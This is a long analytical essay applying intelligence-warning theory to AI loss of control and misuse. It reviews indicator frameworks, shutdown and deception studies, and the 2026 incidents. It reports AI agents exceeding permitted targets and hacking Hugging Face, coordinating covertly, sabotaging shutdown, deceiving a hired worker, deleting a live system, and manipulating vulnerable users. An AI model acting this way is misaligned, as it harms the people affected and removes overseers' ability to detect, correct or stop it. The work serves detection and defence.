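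The example supports only half of his case. It shows that an unprepared country can suffer a tactical surprise, but also that strategic warning failed to produce the preparation that is supposed to justify it. Davis offers a better result from the early 1990s, when an American effort defused preparations for war between India and Pakistan. However, he writes that such successes depended on evidence that was decisive to an experienced analyst, even if it was not conclusive, which is much more than a general sense of danger.

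### The case for specific intelligence

Erik Dahl, a retired US Navy officer who teaches at the Naval Postgraduate School, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same attacks. In *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, a May 2008 Belfer Center policy brief, he disputes the conventional view that the agencies lacked imagination, neglected strategic intelligence and were badly organised. He argues that investigators who study only successful attacks will always find overlooked warnings but can't tell which kind of warning would have worked, so he studies plots that the authorities stopped.

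He describes three of them:

- In 1993 a group planned to bomb the United Nations headquarters, two tunnels and other landmarks in New York. The FBI had an informant among the plotters, and the police arrested them as they were mixing the explosive.
- Six men from Lackawanna, New York, attended an al-Qaeda training camp in 2001. An anonymous tip brought them to the FBI's attention, and intercepted emails and a detainee's statements added to the case.
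- In 2007 the authorities arrested six men over a plan to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey. A shop clerk had reported a video that showed them firing weapons and calling for jihad. The FBI then watched them for 15 months and placed two informants in the group.

In each case the authorities had precise information about particular people. Dahl concludes that such information, together with officials willing to listen, prevents attacks, and that more imagination or better strategic analysis would not have done so. According to a summary by START, an American terrorism research consortium, his later book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* reaches the same conclusion from a larger set of failures and successes. For conventional attacks, Dahl puts more weight on officials' willingness to listen. He notes that intelligence was available before both Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway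 six months later, but Admiral Nimitz was ready to believe it before Midway, while the commanders at Pearl Harbor had not been.

Dahl explains the appeal of specific intelligence in START's *Dr Erik Dahl speaks about intelligence failure and his unique map improvement*. An official who is given a fine piece of analysis "isn't going to buy it unless it's accompanied by some darn solid evidence", he says. His example is a warning to the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, that terrorists might hijack airliners and use them as bombs. The warning didn't convince officials because it lacked solid evidence. This qualifies Davis's statement that the warning was believed. Officials may well have believed that al-Qaeda would attack but doubted that it would do so in a way that required expensive action from their own agency.

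Dahl's method favours his conclusion, though. Police can't arrest plotters without knowing who they are, so a collection of foiled plots will always involve specific intelligence. Broad warning can also help by prompting general precautions. A locked cockpit door may discourage a hijacker who never appears in any file, and a hospital that has rehearsed its response may save people after an attack that still counts as a failure. Dahl's cases cannot show how often this happens. There are also few of them, and in the Lackawanna case the men were not actively plotting an attack when they were arrested.

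Dahl's most interesting case is the New York plot, because the same agencies had failed to prevent the bombing of the World Trade Center a few months earlier. He thinks the bombing led them to search for other extremist groups and made senior officials more willing to listen. But a general realisation that more attacks were likely is close to what Davis means by strategic warning, and it directed the search that produced the informant's information. Dahl and Davis therefore seem to disagree mainly about whether analysis can create that realisation or whether it takes an actual attack.

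Dahl later applied his argument to a danger without a human enemy. In NSI's *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure* (2023), he attributes the American failure over the pandemic to a strategic warning that had little effect, a lack of specific intelligence as the threat developed, and unreceptive decision-makers. In *Warnings Unheeded, Again* (2020), he points out that the virus, like the hijackers, was in the country well before anyone recognised it. Pandemic warning also depends more on medical surveillance than on intelligence agencies, so the specific information has to come from people whose main job isn't intelligence.

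### Waiting for certainty at Pearl Harbor

A preference for specific evidence becomes dangerous when officials refuse to act without it. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024), published by the US Army War College, criticises military plans that begin only when intelligence provides "unambiguous" warning of war. Copple recalls a planning session where officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define the term and ended further from agreement than when they started.

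In the usual scheme, evidence moves from strategic to ambiguous to unambiguous warning in the last days before war. In a US Army War College interview about the article *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple describes unambiguous warning as an ideal form of tactical warning that arrives two days to a week ahead. This sequence occurred before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. American and British intelligence warned of an attack three months in advance, Russian forces then massed near the border, and field hospitals appeared there a few days before the invasion. Germany and France were still caught off guard because they did not believe President Putin was serious.

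Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, strategic warning did not lead to tactical warning. On 30 December 1940 Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded naval forces in Hawaii, had told his superiors that a war with Japan would probably begin with an air strike there. Naval war games had opened with the same attack. On 27 November 1941 the Navy issued a war warning that Japanese forces might make a sudden move in any direction, but naval analysts in Hawaii expected the move to be against British Malaya. Three days later Japanese forces changed their radio call signs. Their fleet then kept radio silence on its way to Hawaii while stations on land sent false traffic, and the fleet intelligence officer assumed that the carriers were still in home waters.

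Secrecy made the problem worse. The Navy knew that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, often a sign that a country expects to leave its embassies soon, but it did not tell Army intelligence in Hawaii. It also did not share the war warning with that office, although the Army's commander, General Short, knew of it. At 7:02 a.m. on 7 December, which by Copple's account was about an hour before the attack, two privates operating an Army radar reported a large group of aircraft. The lieutenant on duty assumed they were American bombers due from the mainland and told the privates to disregard them.

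Copple concludes that Short and Admiral Kimmel, the fleet commander, had ample warning and waited for information that would remove the remaining doubt. This is persuasive about the war warning, which was explicit and came ten days before the attack. It is less fair to the commanders about the individual signs, some of which pointed elsewhere at the time. Silence from the carriers was consistent with their being in port, and an attack on Malaya was a reasonable expectation (Japan also invaded Malaya). Grabo takes a middle position, writing that the available reconnaissance aircraft could have averted the disaster if commanders had used them fully to search for the Japanese force. To order a search, commanders only needed to think an attack on Hawaii was likely enough to justify the fuel.

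Copple recommends that planners act on ambiguous warning, based on an adversary's posture and readiness for war. Waiting for clear warning is risky, as Israel found in 1973 when it expected 48 hours' notice of an Egyptian attack and got less. Her proposal will produce more responses to attacks that never come, so it suits measures that use few resources and can be reversed, such as a search, better than full mobilisation.

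### The lead-time condition

Whether a warning is early enough depends on what people have to do with it. Let the clock start when the first detectable sign appears. A warning can prevent the harm only if

*D* + *C* + *R* < *H*

where *D* is the time until someone detects the sign and conveys what it means, *C* is the time needed to decide, *R* is the time needed to carry out the response, and *H* is the time until the harm arrives. Lead time is the interval between a usable warning and the harm, or *H* − *D*. The condition therefore says that deciding and responding must take less time than the lead time.

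Detection here includes more than a sensor reading. Copple cites Thomas Mahnken's four-step chain: a service collects evidence of an enemy action, analysts interpret it, decision-makers receive the interpretation and choose whether to act, and those who act choose correctly or not. At Pearl Harbor the radar collected the evidence almost at once, but the lieutenant misinterpreted it, so no warning reached a decision-maker and *D* lasted until the bombs fell. Had he interpreted it correctly, an hour might have been enough to man the guns and launch some fighters, but it would not have been enough to search the ocean for the carriers.

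The table gives an invented case in which the harm arrives 72 hours after the first sign.

| Situation | Detection | Decision | Response | Total | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 48 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 84 hours | No |
| Someone already has authority to act | 48 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | 73 hours | No |
| The response is also rehearsed | 48 hours | 1 hour | 6 hours | 55 hours | Yes |
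| The same preparation, but slower detection | 70 hours | 1 hour | 6 hours | 77 hours | No |

Davis's argument applies to the middle rows. A strategic warning that arrives months earlier gives a government time to decide who may act and to practise the response, which shortens *C* and *R* even if nobody knows the date of the attack. It can also shorten *D* if it leads someone to fund better collection. Dahl's argument applies to the last row, where good preparation fails because nobody has specific information in time.

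Averages can mislead because real times vary. Suppose the harm takes 36 hours to arrive in half of all cases and 108 hours in the other half. The average is still 72 hours, but a response that takes 55 hours fails half the time. The condition is also too strict for harm that builds up gradually. For example, a response to an epidemic that comes after the first deaths can still protect other people. If a catastrophe is irreversible, however, a late response may achieve nothing.

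### General warnings about AI and a specific intrusion

AI has been the subject of many strategic warnings in Davis's sense, which covers dangers that are plausible and potentially very damaging but whose likelihood nobody can assess with confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to bring about loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as operating autonomously. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. This warning does not meet the standard of Grabo, who called strategic warning a forecast of probable attack. It also does not identify a system, a place or a date.

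In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were being tested on their skill at cyberattacks, and Hugging Face was not supposed to be a target. The main events can be dated from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
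| 11 July | The intrusion begins | 0 |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it publicly | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | 46 |

OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents a week after it had ended, when containment could still prevent further harm but not the intrusion itself. The victim had publicly disclosed the intrusion four days earlier. In the lead-time condition, *D* was nine days at OpenAI and *H* was at most two, so no improvement in deciding or responding would have been enough without faster detection.

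METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Any of this traffic that came before the break-in was a possible early sign. OpenAI would not have needed to know which company was at risk to act on it, because contact between agents that should have been isolated was reason enough to stop the evaluation.

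METR also judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. An analyst watching for hostility towards people or an attempt to escape human control might therefore have missed the case. Davis's point about small innovations in the mode of attack applies even when there is no attacker in the ordinary sense.

The incident fits Dahl's account better than Davis's in one respect, since further general warnings about AI would have given OpenAI little of what it needed to know on 11 July. But specific intelligence about the agents should have been easier to get than intelligence about terrorists. The FBI has to find an informant inside a group that is hiding from it, while a developer runs the agents on its own systems and can record what they do. A general warning is enough to justify that monitoring before anyone knows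 what it will find. OpenAI later announced training pauses, but they came too late to affect this intrusion.

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI systems, also had trouble in its own test runs that July. Those runs ended soon after the trouble was detected, so deciding and responding took little of the available time. Such a quick response is easier in a test than in ordinary use, because stopping an experiment loses the institute some data, whereas a company that shuts down a product also cuts off the customers who depend on it.

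## Indicator lists for AI loss of control

A developer that records its agents' actions still has to know which records should worry it. Four groups offered answers in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) listed seven behaviours to watch for, and a team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing combined thirteen measured traits into one score. Researchers at Arcadia Impact, which runs a research programme on AI governance, looked for traces that people outside the AI companies could see. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counts incidents that users report. None of these groups had a confirmed catastrophe to check its work against, but two questions that apply to a military list also apply to theirs: whether the threat could develop without the sign, and how often the sign appears when there is no threat.

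### IST's seven indicators

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adopts the intelligence method directly. It keeps the method's distinction between indicators and indications, and counts documented cases from both the laboratory and ordinary use as indications.

The list came out of four closed meetings that IST held between April and October 2025 with AI companies, safety researchers, academics and policy experts. IST also interviewed researchers and engineers and ran two tabletop exercises about an AI crisis. It limited the work to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the agents that developers build on them.

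- Scheming is the covert pursuit of unintended aims by a system that appears to comply. Analysts would look for gaps or contradictions in its written reasoning, and for justifications it made up afterwards.
- Manipulation means picking out vulnerable users or weakly supervised settings and exploiting them. It includes coordination with other AI systems to get around human control.
- Deception is the systematic creation of false beliefs in people, through misstatement or through leaving out something important. One sign is that a system's answers in tests differ from its answers in ordinary use.
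- Self-preserving behaviour is the avoidance of shutdown, correction or replacement. Hiding an error counts, and so does returning to old behaviour after a safety update.
- Unauthorized resource acquisition means obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond what the operators allowed. Unusual network connections and permission requests may reveal it.
- Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system competently pursues a goal that looked right in training but is wrong elsewhere. In IST's example, a chatbot that learned to earn high satisfaction ratings agrees with users even when they hold dangerous misconceptions.
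- Model and behaviour drift is the gradual weakening of safe behaviour through updates, user feedback and unusual cases. IST places self-improvement here as a future concern, meaning that a system changes its own design or training.

Nearly everything on IST's list is a behaviour. The list has no entry for hacking skill or for the ability to work for days without help. An analyst who used only this list might learn that a system tends to resist correction, but not whether it could do so successfully. Capabilities are the closest equivalents to the military preparations that Grabo valued most.

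### What IST's eleven cases are worth

IST matched 11 documented cases to the indicators, some to more than one. Scheming and self-preserving behaviour have four cases each, deception has three, goal misgeneralization has two, and manipulation and drift have one each. Unauthorized resource acquisition has none, although the report's summary states that all seven have already appeared. *Something Mysterious Is Happening* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) states more cautiously that some of the indicators have appeared.

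The gap is partly due to how incidents are classified. In a test before the release of GPT-4, the model got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out, by claiming to have a vision impairment. IST treats this as deception, but it also fits IST's definition of unauthorized resource acquisition, which includes recruiting people through manipulation. This overlap makes it easy to count one event as several signs.

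The cases also differ greatly in strength. One of the better ones is a study in which models trained on user feedback learned to single out users who were open to manipulation, even when only 2% of users were, and behaved properly towards everyone else. Random error would not produce such a selective pattern.

The shutdown experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, are harder to interpret. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials to continue its task. When the researchers stated more clearly that shutdown took priority, some models still interfered, but less often. This drop suggests that many of the original cases came from training that rewards finishing the task. Resisting shutdown to finish a task is still a problem, but it is weaker evidence of a general drive to survive.

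The case for insecure code is weaker still. Researchers found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files, and IST counts this as goal misgeneralization. But the models had learned from public code with the same kinds of flaw, and IST gives no comparable figure for human programmers. Without one, the finding is little evidence of a control problem. Under concealed reasoning, IST cites *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, a study whose title is at least partly encouraging for people who monitor AI systems.

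Another difficulty is that IST accepts laboratory results as indications. An experiment shows what a system will do under conditions that researchers have arranged. This is useful to know, but it does not show that a loss of control is under way, just as a military exercise does not show that an army is preparing for war.

IST based its list partly on behaviours already observed, so six of the seven indicators had at least one matching case when the list was published. By contrast, Grabo expected even a major mobilisation to produce only a small fraction of the indicators on a comprehensive list. When almost every indicator is present in normal times, the appearance of another can hardly serve as the warning. Analysts have to watch how often the behaviours occur, how serious they are and whether they occur together, and IST's warning levels use these measures.

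### Thirteen aspects and one score

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to solve the problem of how to combine indicators. They borrowed the idea from criminology that harmful conduct needs a motive, the ability to act on it and weak control, and split these three factors into 13 aspects.

| Factor | Aspects |
|---|---|
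| Misaligned motive (*M*) | Curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI interests over human ones, sycophancy |
| Harm-enabling capability (*C*) | Autonomy, cyber capability, capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
| Monitoring evasion (*E*) | Situational awareness, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), deception, persuasion, sabotage of controls |

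The researchers measured the aspects with 29 tasks, most of them from existing benchmarks, and multiplied the three factor scores:

loss-of-control score = *M* × *C* × *E*

Multiplication reflects the theory that all three factors have to be present. If any factor is zero, so is the total.

The team tested 13 models. Three were proprietary (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) and ten were open, including five from Alibaba's Qwen family. Scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. They look small mainly because each is the product of three numbers below 1. A score of 0.06 corresponds to a typical factor of about 0.39, and 0.17 to about 0.55. The scores are not probabilities, and nobody knows what score would be dangerous, since no system has yet seriously escaped control.

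The scores for individual aspects are more informative than the total. The models differed little in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability, scoring between 0.58 and 0.74, but varied much more in autonomy and cyber capability. Situational awareness averaged 0.71, while sandbagging averaged only 0.18 and sabotage 0.21, so most models could recognise that they were being watched but far fewer acted against the people watching. Extended reasoning raised the motive scores by 18% to 33% in the three Qwen models tested with and without it.

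To test whether the score predicts failures, the researchers built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 variations each, for a total of 400 cases. A second model, GPT-4.1, reviewed the full record of each run. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful objective and the reviewer missed it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

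That is a strong result from a small sample. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, but it treats the models as independent, and models from the same family are not really independent. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the score accounts for only about a third of the variation in failures.

It is also unclear whether the failures represent loss of control. In one published example, the researchers instruct the agent to keep a hidden copy of some attack code before deleting the original. An agent that does so is obeying a harmful instruction, which is closer to misuse than to loss of control. The scenarios also combine the same aspects that make up the score, so the two should agree to some extent. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the score only in contained simulations and that more realistic ones are needed.

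An experiment on one Qwen model gives the framework some further support, suggesting that the measured motives contribute to failure in these simulations. Extra training against the model's worst motives cut the failure rate from 32% to 25%. Combining that training with telling the reviewing model about the target's particular weaknesses cut the rate to 22%.

One weakness is the averaging of aspects within each factor. If the five motives count equally, a model with the maximum score for self-preservation and zero for the other four gets only 0.2 for motive. Averaging can also hide a missing capability. Qwen3-14B is poor at acting autonomously, yet its overall score is comparable to the much larger MiniMax-M2.5's, possibly in part because it retains hazardous knowledge, which the capability factor also counts. But an AI system cannot use knowledge to escape control if it cannot carry out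 a plan.

### Traces visible from outside

The tests above need access to a model, and the company that runs the model holds the best records of its behaviour. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked how much outsiders could learn from open sources such as public posts, company filings and internet records. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 practitioners, including AI safety researchers and people who use open sources to track weapons proliferation.

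Bollinger and colleagues start from two threat models. The first is a power-seeking agent that leaves the environment where its developer placed it and acquires resources for itself. They judged in June 2026 that current systems had not fully demonstrated the necessary abilities. The second, which they call institutional compromise, is an agent that goes beyond the role for which an organisation legitimately deployed it. They give this model priority because it requires no new capability. Their example is an Amazon Web Services coding agent that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, and service was out for 13 hours.

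They rated 12 traces by how feasible it is to observe them and how much an observation would help detection.

| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts from users that show defiant, goal-directed or manipulative behaviour | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run AI models for customers | Medium | High |
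| Plausible explanations that obscure what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies on other infrastructure | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
| Procurement, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Public code repositories, including leaked keys and unapproved AI use | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
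| Suppliers' security and supply chains before deployment | Medium | Medium |
| Statistical patterns in agents' infrastructure, such as default cloud providers | Medium | Medium |
| Anomalies in a chain of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low |

The ratings come from expert judgement, and the interviewees are anonymous. Nobody measured how often harmless agents leave each trace. This matters most for excessive thoroughness, which Bollinger and colleagues rate highly on both counts. People who use AI assistants will have seen them rewrite a whole file many times when asked to change one line. State-level sophistication applied to a trivial task is rarer and would be a stronger indicator.

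Network traffic has a similar weakness. Advanced models need large amounts of computing power, and a small number of cloud providers supply most of it, so Bollinger and colleagues call the point where agents connect to these providers the most reliable place for detection. But almost every harmless agent connects there too, so an analyst also has to know which traffic the agents' operators authorised. The paper is inconsistent about who could monitor the traffic. It says that outsiders can do so without privileged access, but also that the cloud providers are the ones who can see it and that structured data-sharing is needed.

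Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Analysts using open sources cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and many of the most diagnostic traces are in private logs. Outsiders also see less when an agent runs on its owner's machines than when it runs in the cloud. The paper describes its frameworks as exploratory because no confirmed real-world case exists to validate them against.

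### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory already monitors the most feasible trace in the table, transcripts that users publish. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has run the Observatory since November 2025, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. It collects posts on X in which people describe how AI systems behaved. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the Observatory counts an incident when clear evidence suggests scheming or related behaviour. Tommy Shaffer Shane, a member of the Centre, was also the expert adviser to Bollinger and colleagues, so their high rating for this method is not independent.

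Most of the incidents are small. In August an agent working for an Australian gym member removed another person from the waiting list for a class to give its user the place. It later apologised but could not put the other person back. In more troubling cases, systems imitated their users and in effect gave themselves permission to act.

In its first report, published in March 2026, the Centre found that credible incidents had risen 4.9-fold over the collection period. Its announcement, which SoylentNews reposted as *Centre for Long-Term Resilience finds a 5x increase in scheming-related AI incidents*, compares this with a 1.7-fold rise in online discussion of scheming and a 1.3-fold rise in negative discussion of AI in general. The comparison makes it less likely that incidents rose only because people were talking more about the subject. It does not show that agents became more likely to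 misbehave, because the number of agents at work may have grown just as quickly. To show that, the Observatory would need the number of incidents per task, which depends on task data held by the companies.

As of late August, the Observatory had recorded more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of 2026. June was probably a quiet month, so part of the rise in July was a return to the usual level. If July had about 300 incidents and June about 155, the other months account for roughly 1,150, or about 190 a month even if the total includes all of August.

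Severity may be a better guide. Most incidents caused no great harm, but the share in the more serious classes has been rising, as Arab 48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports. Heavier use alone is less likely to explain a rising share than a rising count, although people may have become more inclined to post about serious cases.

The Observatory expects its count to be too low, and it very likely is, because someone has to notice an incident, recognise it and post about it on X. The sample is also skewed, because most of the reports come from software developers. People would rarely post about an agent that slowly takes over decisions in a hospital or a ministry, or about one used only by those who built it. Shaffer Shane has asked companies to disclose minor incidents and near misses as well as serious ones.

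### Cases from the summer of 2026

The summer's incidents provided clear cases of unauthorized resource acquisition, which IST's list had lacked in February. *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), describes how agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents also coordinated with each other, behavior that IST lists under manipulation. According to Arab 48, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out a hacking campaign against real people during a cybersecurity test. The Institute classed it as a serious incident.

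These incidents are stronger indications than most of IST's original cases because they had real victims. But several of the agents were being tested on their hacking skill, so the hacking was expected. The concern is that they went beyond their permitted targets. The incidents also came from similar kinds of test, so they are not fully independent signs.

According to Arab 48, OpenAI staff noticed signs of uncontrolled behaviour in advanced agents weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If so, there were early indications, but outsiders could not have known about them. Verma (2026), who co-wrote IST's list, argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

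### Steps that a loss of control must pass through

The signs that are unavoidable depend on how control is lost. A literature review by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found two distinctions that help here. In an active loss of control, the AI system undermines human control, while in a passive one people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Either kind may happen suddenly or build up over years.

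An active loss of control has a few steps that are hard to avoid. The system must be able to act for long periods without help. It must do something that people would stop if they could, and it must either withstand their attempts to stop it or keep them from noticing that they need to. To continue outside its developer's control, it must also get computing power elsewhere. The table applies this reasoning to the main signs. Few studies have measured how often these signs appear in ordinary use, so the entries are judgements.

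| Sign | Type | Necessary for an active loss of control? | In harmless operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Capability | Yes | Very common, because companies sell it |
| Chemical, biological or nuclear capability | Capability | No | Common in large models |
| Situational awareness | Mostly capability | Only if the system hides its aims | Common |
| Sycophancy | Behaviour | No | Very common |
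| Goal misgeneralization | Behaviour | No, since other faults could have the same effect | Common, and hard to tell from ordinary error |
| Drift | Behaviour | No | Common after updates |
| Deception | Behaviour | Only if the system hides its aims | False statements are common, deliberate ones less so |
| Resistance to shutdown | Behaviour | Usually, once people try to intervene | Uncommon outside tests |
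| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Behaviour | Yes, if the system leaves its developer's control | Uncommon in serious forms |
| Sabotage of controls | Behaviour | Not always | Uncommon |

Signs of capability, like troop movements in military warning, work best for ruling a danger out. A model that cannot carry out a long plan is not about to escape, whatever its motives. Once a model has that ability, the sign is little further evidence of danger, because the same ability makes the model useful.

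Resistance to shutdown and unauthorized resource acquisition are better indicators, because both are hard for an escaping system to avoid and neither should be routine in a well-run deployment. A single blocked permission request is weak evidence, since agents often run into access limits. Repeated attempts to reach systems outside the task are much stronger evidence, and a developer can see them in its own logs. However, these signs may appear only once the system is already acting against its operators.

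Scheming and deliberate deception are potentially strong signs of loss of control, but they are hard to establish because they depend on what the system was trying to do. A false answer may be a lie, a guess or a mistake. False answers are stronger evidence of deception when they consistently favour one outcome or occur only with some users.

None of this covers passive loss of control. An organisation can lose control by giving an AI system more and more authority, even if the system never schemes, resists or seizes anything. Barrett and colleagues note that an AI may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. A model with harmless motives would score near zero on Huang and colleagues' framework, however dependent people had become on the model.

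The unavoidable step in the passive case is that people stop checking. Bollinger and colleagues recognise this, and their institutional records come closest to measuring it. An organisation could get closer still by recording how often its staff reject or correct an agent's work. A falling rate could mean either that the agent has improved or that staff have stopped reading its work. To tell which, the organisation could occasionally insert known errors and count how many its staff catch.

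## Indicator lists for AI misuse

Misuse is close to the problem Grabo studied, because the attacker has an aim and must prepare before acting. An analyst could sensibly apply Grabo's five questions to a terrorist group.

Preparations for AI misuse are much smaller than an army's. A few people may need only a rented room or some computers, and the analyst often has no suspect to watch, whereas Grabo knew which governments were dangerous. AI may also shorten the time an attacker spends learning. Learning from a chatbot at home involves fewer witnesses than studying under teachers or working beside colleagues, who might become suspicious.

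### A short list for two attacks

The table lists a few indicators of a biological attack and of a large cyberattack. The entries are judgements. The last column matters most for diagnosticity.

| Attack | Heading | Indicator | Who might see it | Usual innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Capability | People without relevant training gain working laboratory skills | Universities, employers | Study or a new job |
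| Biological | Intent | A group expresses a wish for mass casualties and an interest in disease | Police, relatives, AI developers | Fiction, research, empty talk |
| Biological | Preparation | Someone seeks controlled organisms or genetic material outside normal channels | Suppliers, regulators | A new company or faulty paperwork |
| Cyber | Capability | A group carries out more complex intrusions than before | Security companies, national cyber agencies | Authorised security testing |
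| Cyber | Intent | A political dispute gives a hostile state or group a motive | Intelligence agencies | Most disputes pass without a major attack |
| Cyber | Preparation | Someone probes a target's systems or registers web addresses that imitate it | The target, internet companies | Security research (or ordinary fraud) |

For a biological attack, an attempt to obtain controlled material is probably the best single indicator. An outsider can hardly avoid this step, and few people without a licence have a good reason to take it, but an insider can skip it. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. If that is right, he already had the skills, the equipment and the organism, so only the indicator for intent could have revealed the threat.

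An odd event may not lead to a warning even when people notice it. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from its building in Tokyo, and neighbours complained about the smell. The attack failed because the strain was harmless, and the authorities did not recognise it as an attack. A bad smell has many ordinary causes, so someone could have inferred an attack from the complaints only by combining them with other information about the cult.

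The main difficulty with cyberattacks is telling one kind of attacker from another. Kolva, Ante and Folk (2023), in *Using Intent-Based Indications and Warning to Prevent Terrorist Cyber Attacks*, point out that terrorists and criminals may use the same techniques. Their example is the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in May 2021. The attackers wanted money, and their software did not directly affect the pipeline's control system. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and panic buying then caused fuel shortages. Terrorists who wanted to cause panic could have launched the same attack.

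Kolva and colleagues at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, therefore want indicators of intent that would distinguish terrorists from criminals. They do not supply any, and public information about terrorist groups' cyber operations is very limited, perhaps because the groups conduct few of them or because outsiders cannot see them.

### Warning frameworks for cyber incidents

Analysts had begun to adapt military warning methods to cyberattacks several years before the first AI indicator lists appeared. In *Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents*, Lilly, Ablon and colleagues (2019) responded to a complaint within NATO that its members dealt with cyber incidents only after they had happened. They surveyed the classic American warning methods and proposed an approach that governments and companies could use. They demonstrated it on a November 2018 campaign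 in which the Russian hacking group APT29 sent deceptive emails to American agencies, think tanks and businesses. This single past case can illustrate how the approach works, but it can't show how often it would raise a false alarm.

Three of the four authors also belonged to a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that designed a similar framework for NATO. Ablon, Binnendijk and colleagues (2019), in *Operationalizing Cyberspace as a Military Domain*, divided the work into six steps:

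1. Decide which assets matter most to the mission.
2. Keep a current list of the adversaries most likely to attack them.
3. Write scenarios of how those adversaries might attack.
4. Break each scenario down into signs that someone could observe.
5. Find at least one regularly updated source of data for each sign.
6. Settle who informs whom and what each of them does, and rehearse it.

Ablon and colleagues adapted these steps from *A Framework for Cyber Indications and Warning* (2018) by INSA, an American association of intelligence specialists from government and industry. INSA put planning countermeasures before arranging to collect data. Ablon and colleagues reversed the order because defenders need to know that they can see a sign before they practise responding to it.

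Political events can also serve as warning signs. Ablon and colleagues note that North Korean cyber operations increased after proposals for stricter United Nations sanctions, and that malware detections rose before elections in Turkey, Russia and the United States in 2018. Defenders can use such events to judge when to be more alert, but not to identify the target. An analyst would also have to count the sanctions proposals and elections that no attack followed.

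One difficulty is the volume of events. NATO's cybersecurity chief reported about 550 million suspicious events a day on its networks, although such figures depend heavily on what is classed as suspicious. If only one in a million deserved attention, analysts would still have 550 cases to examine every day.

The scenarios in step 3 also cover only attacks that defenders can imagine. Some past attacks probably went undetected, so defenders could not learn from them, and attackers keep changing their methods. Ablon and colleagues therefore expect scenarios to cover only some attacks.

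Ablon and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, most available indicators come from attacks that have already happened. Such indicators cannot warn the first victims. A web address from an earlier campaign helps defenders only if the attackers use it again or have not yet reached all their targets. During the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak, one security company used data from infected computers to build a detector, which then protected customers the ransomware had not reached.

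Even then, the warning has to be shared quickly. INSA surveyed executives and senior practitioners in industry, government and universities. It found that 54% named the speed of sharing as a constraint, and 54% did not know where or with whom to share warnings. About 80% sent or received warnings as free text, which people usually have to read before anyone can act. Such delays lengthen *D*, the time for detection in the lead-time condition.

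### A trial of novices in the laboratory

AI models do well on written biology tests, but an attacker would also need practical laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

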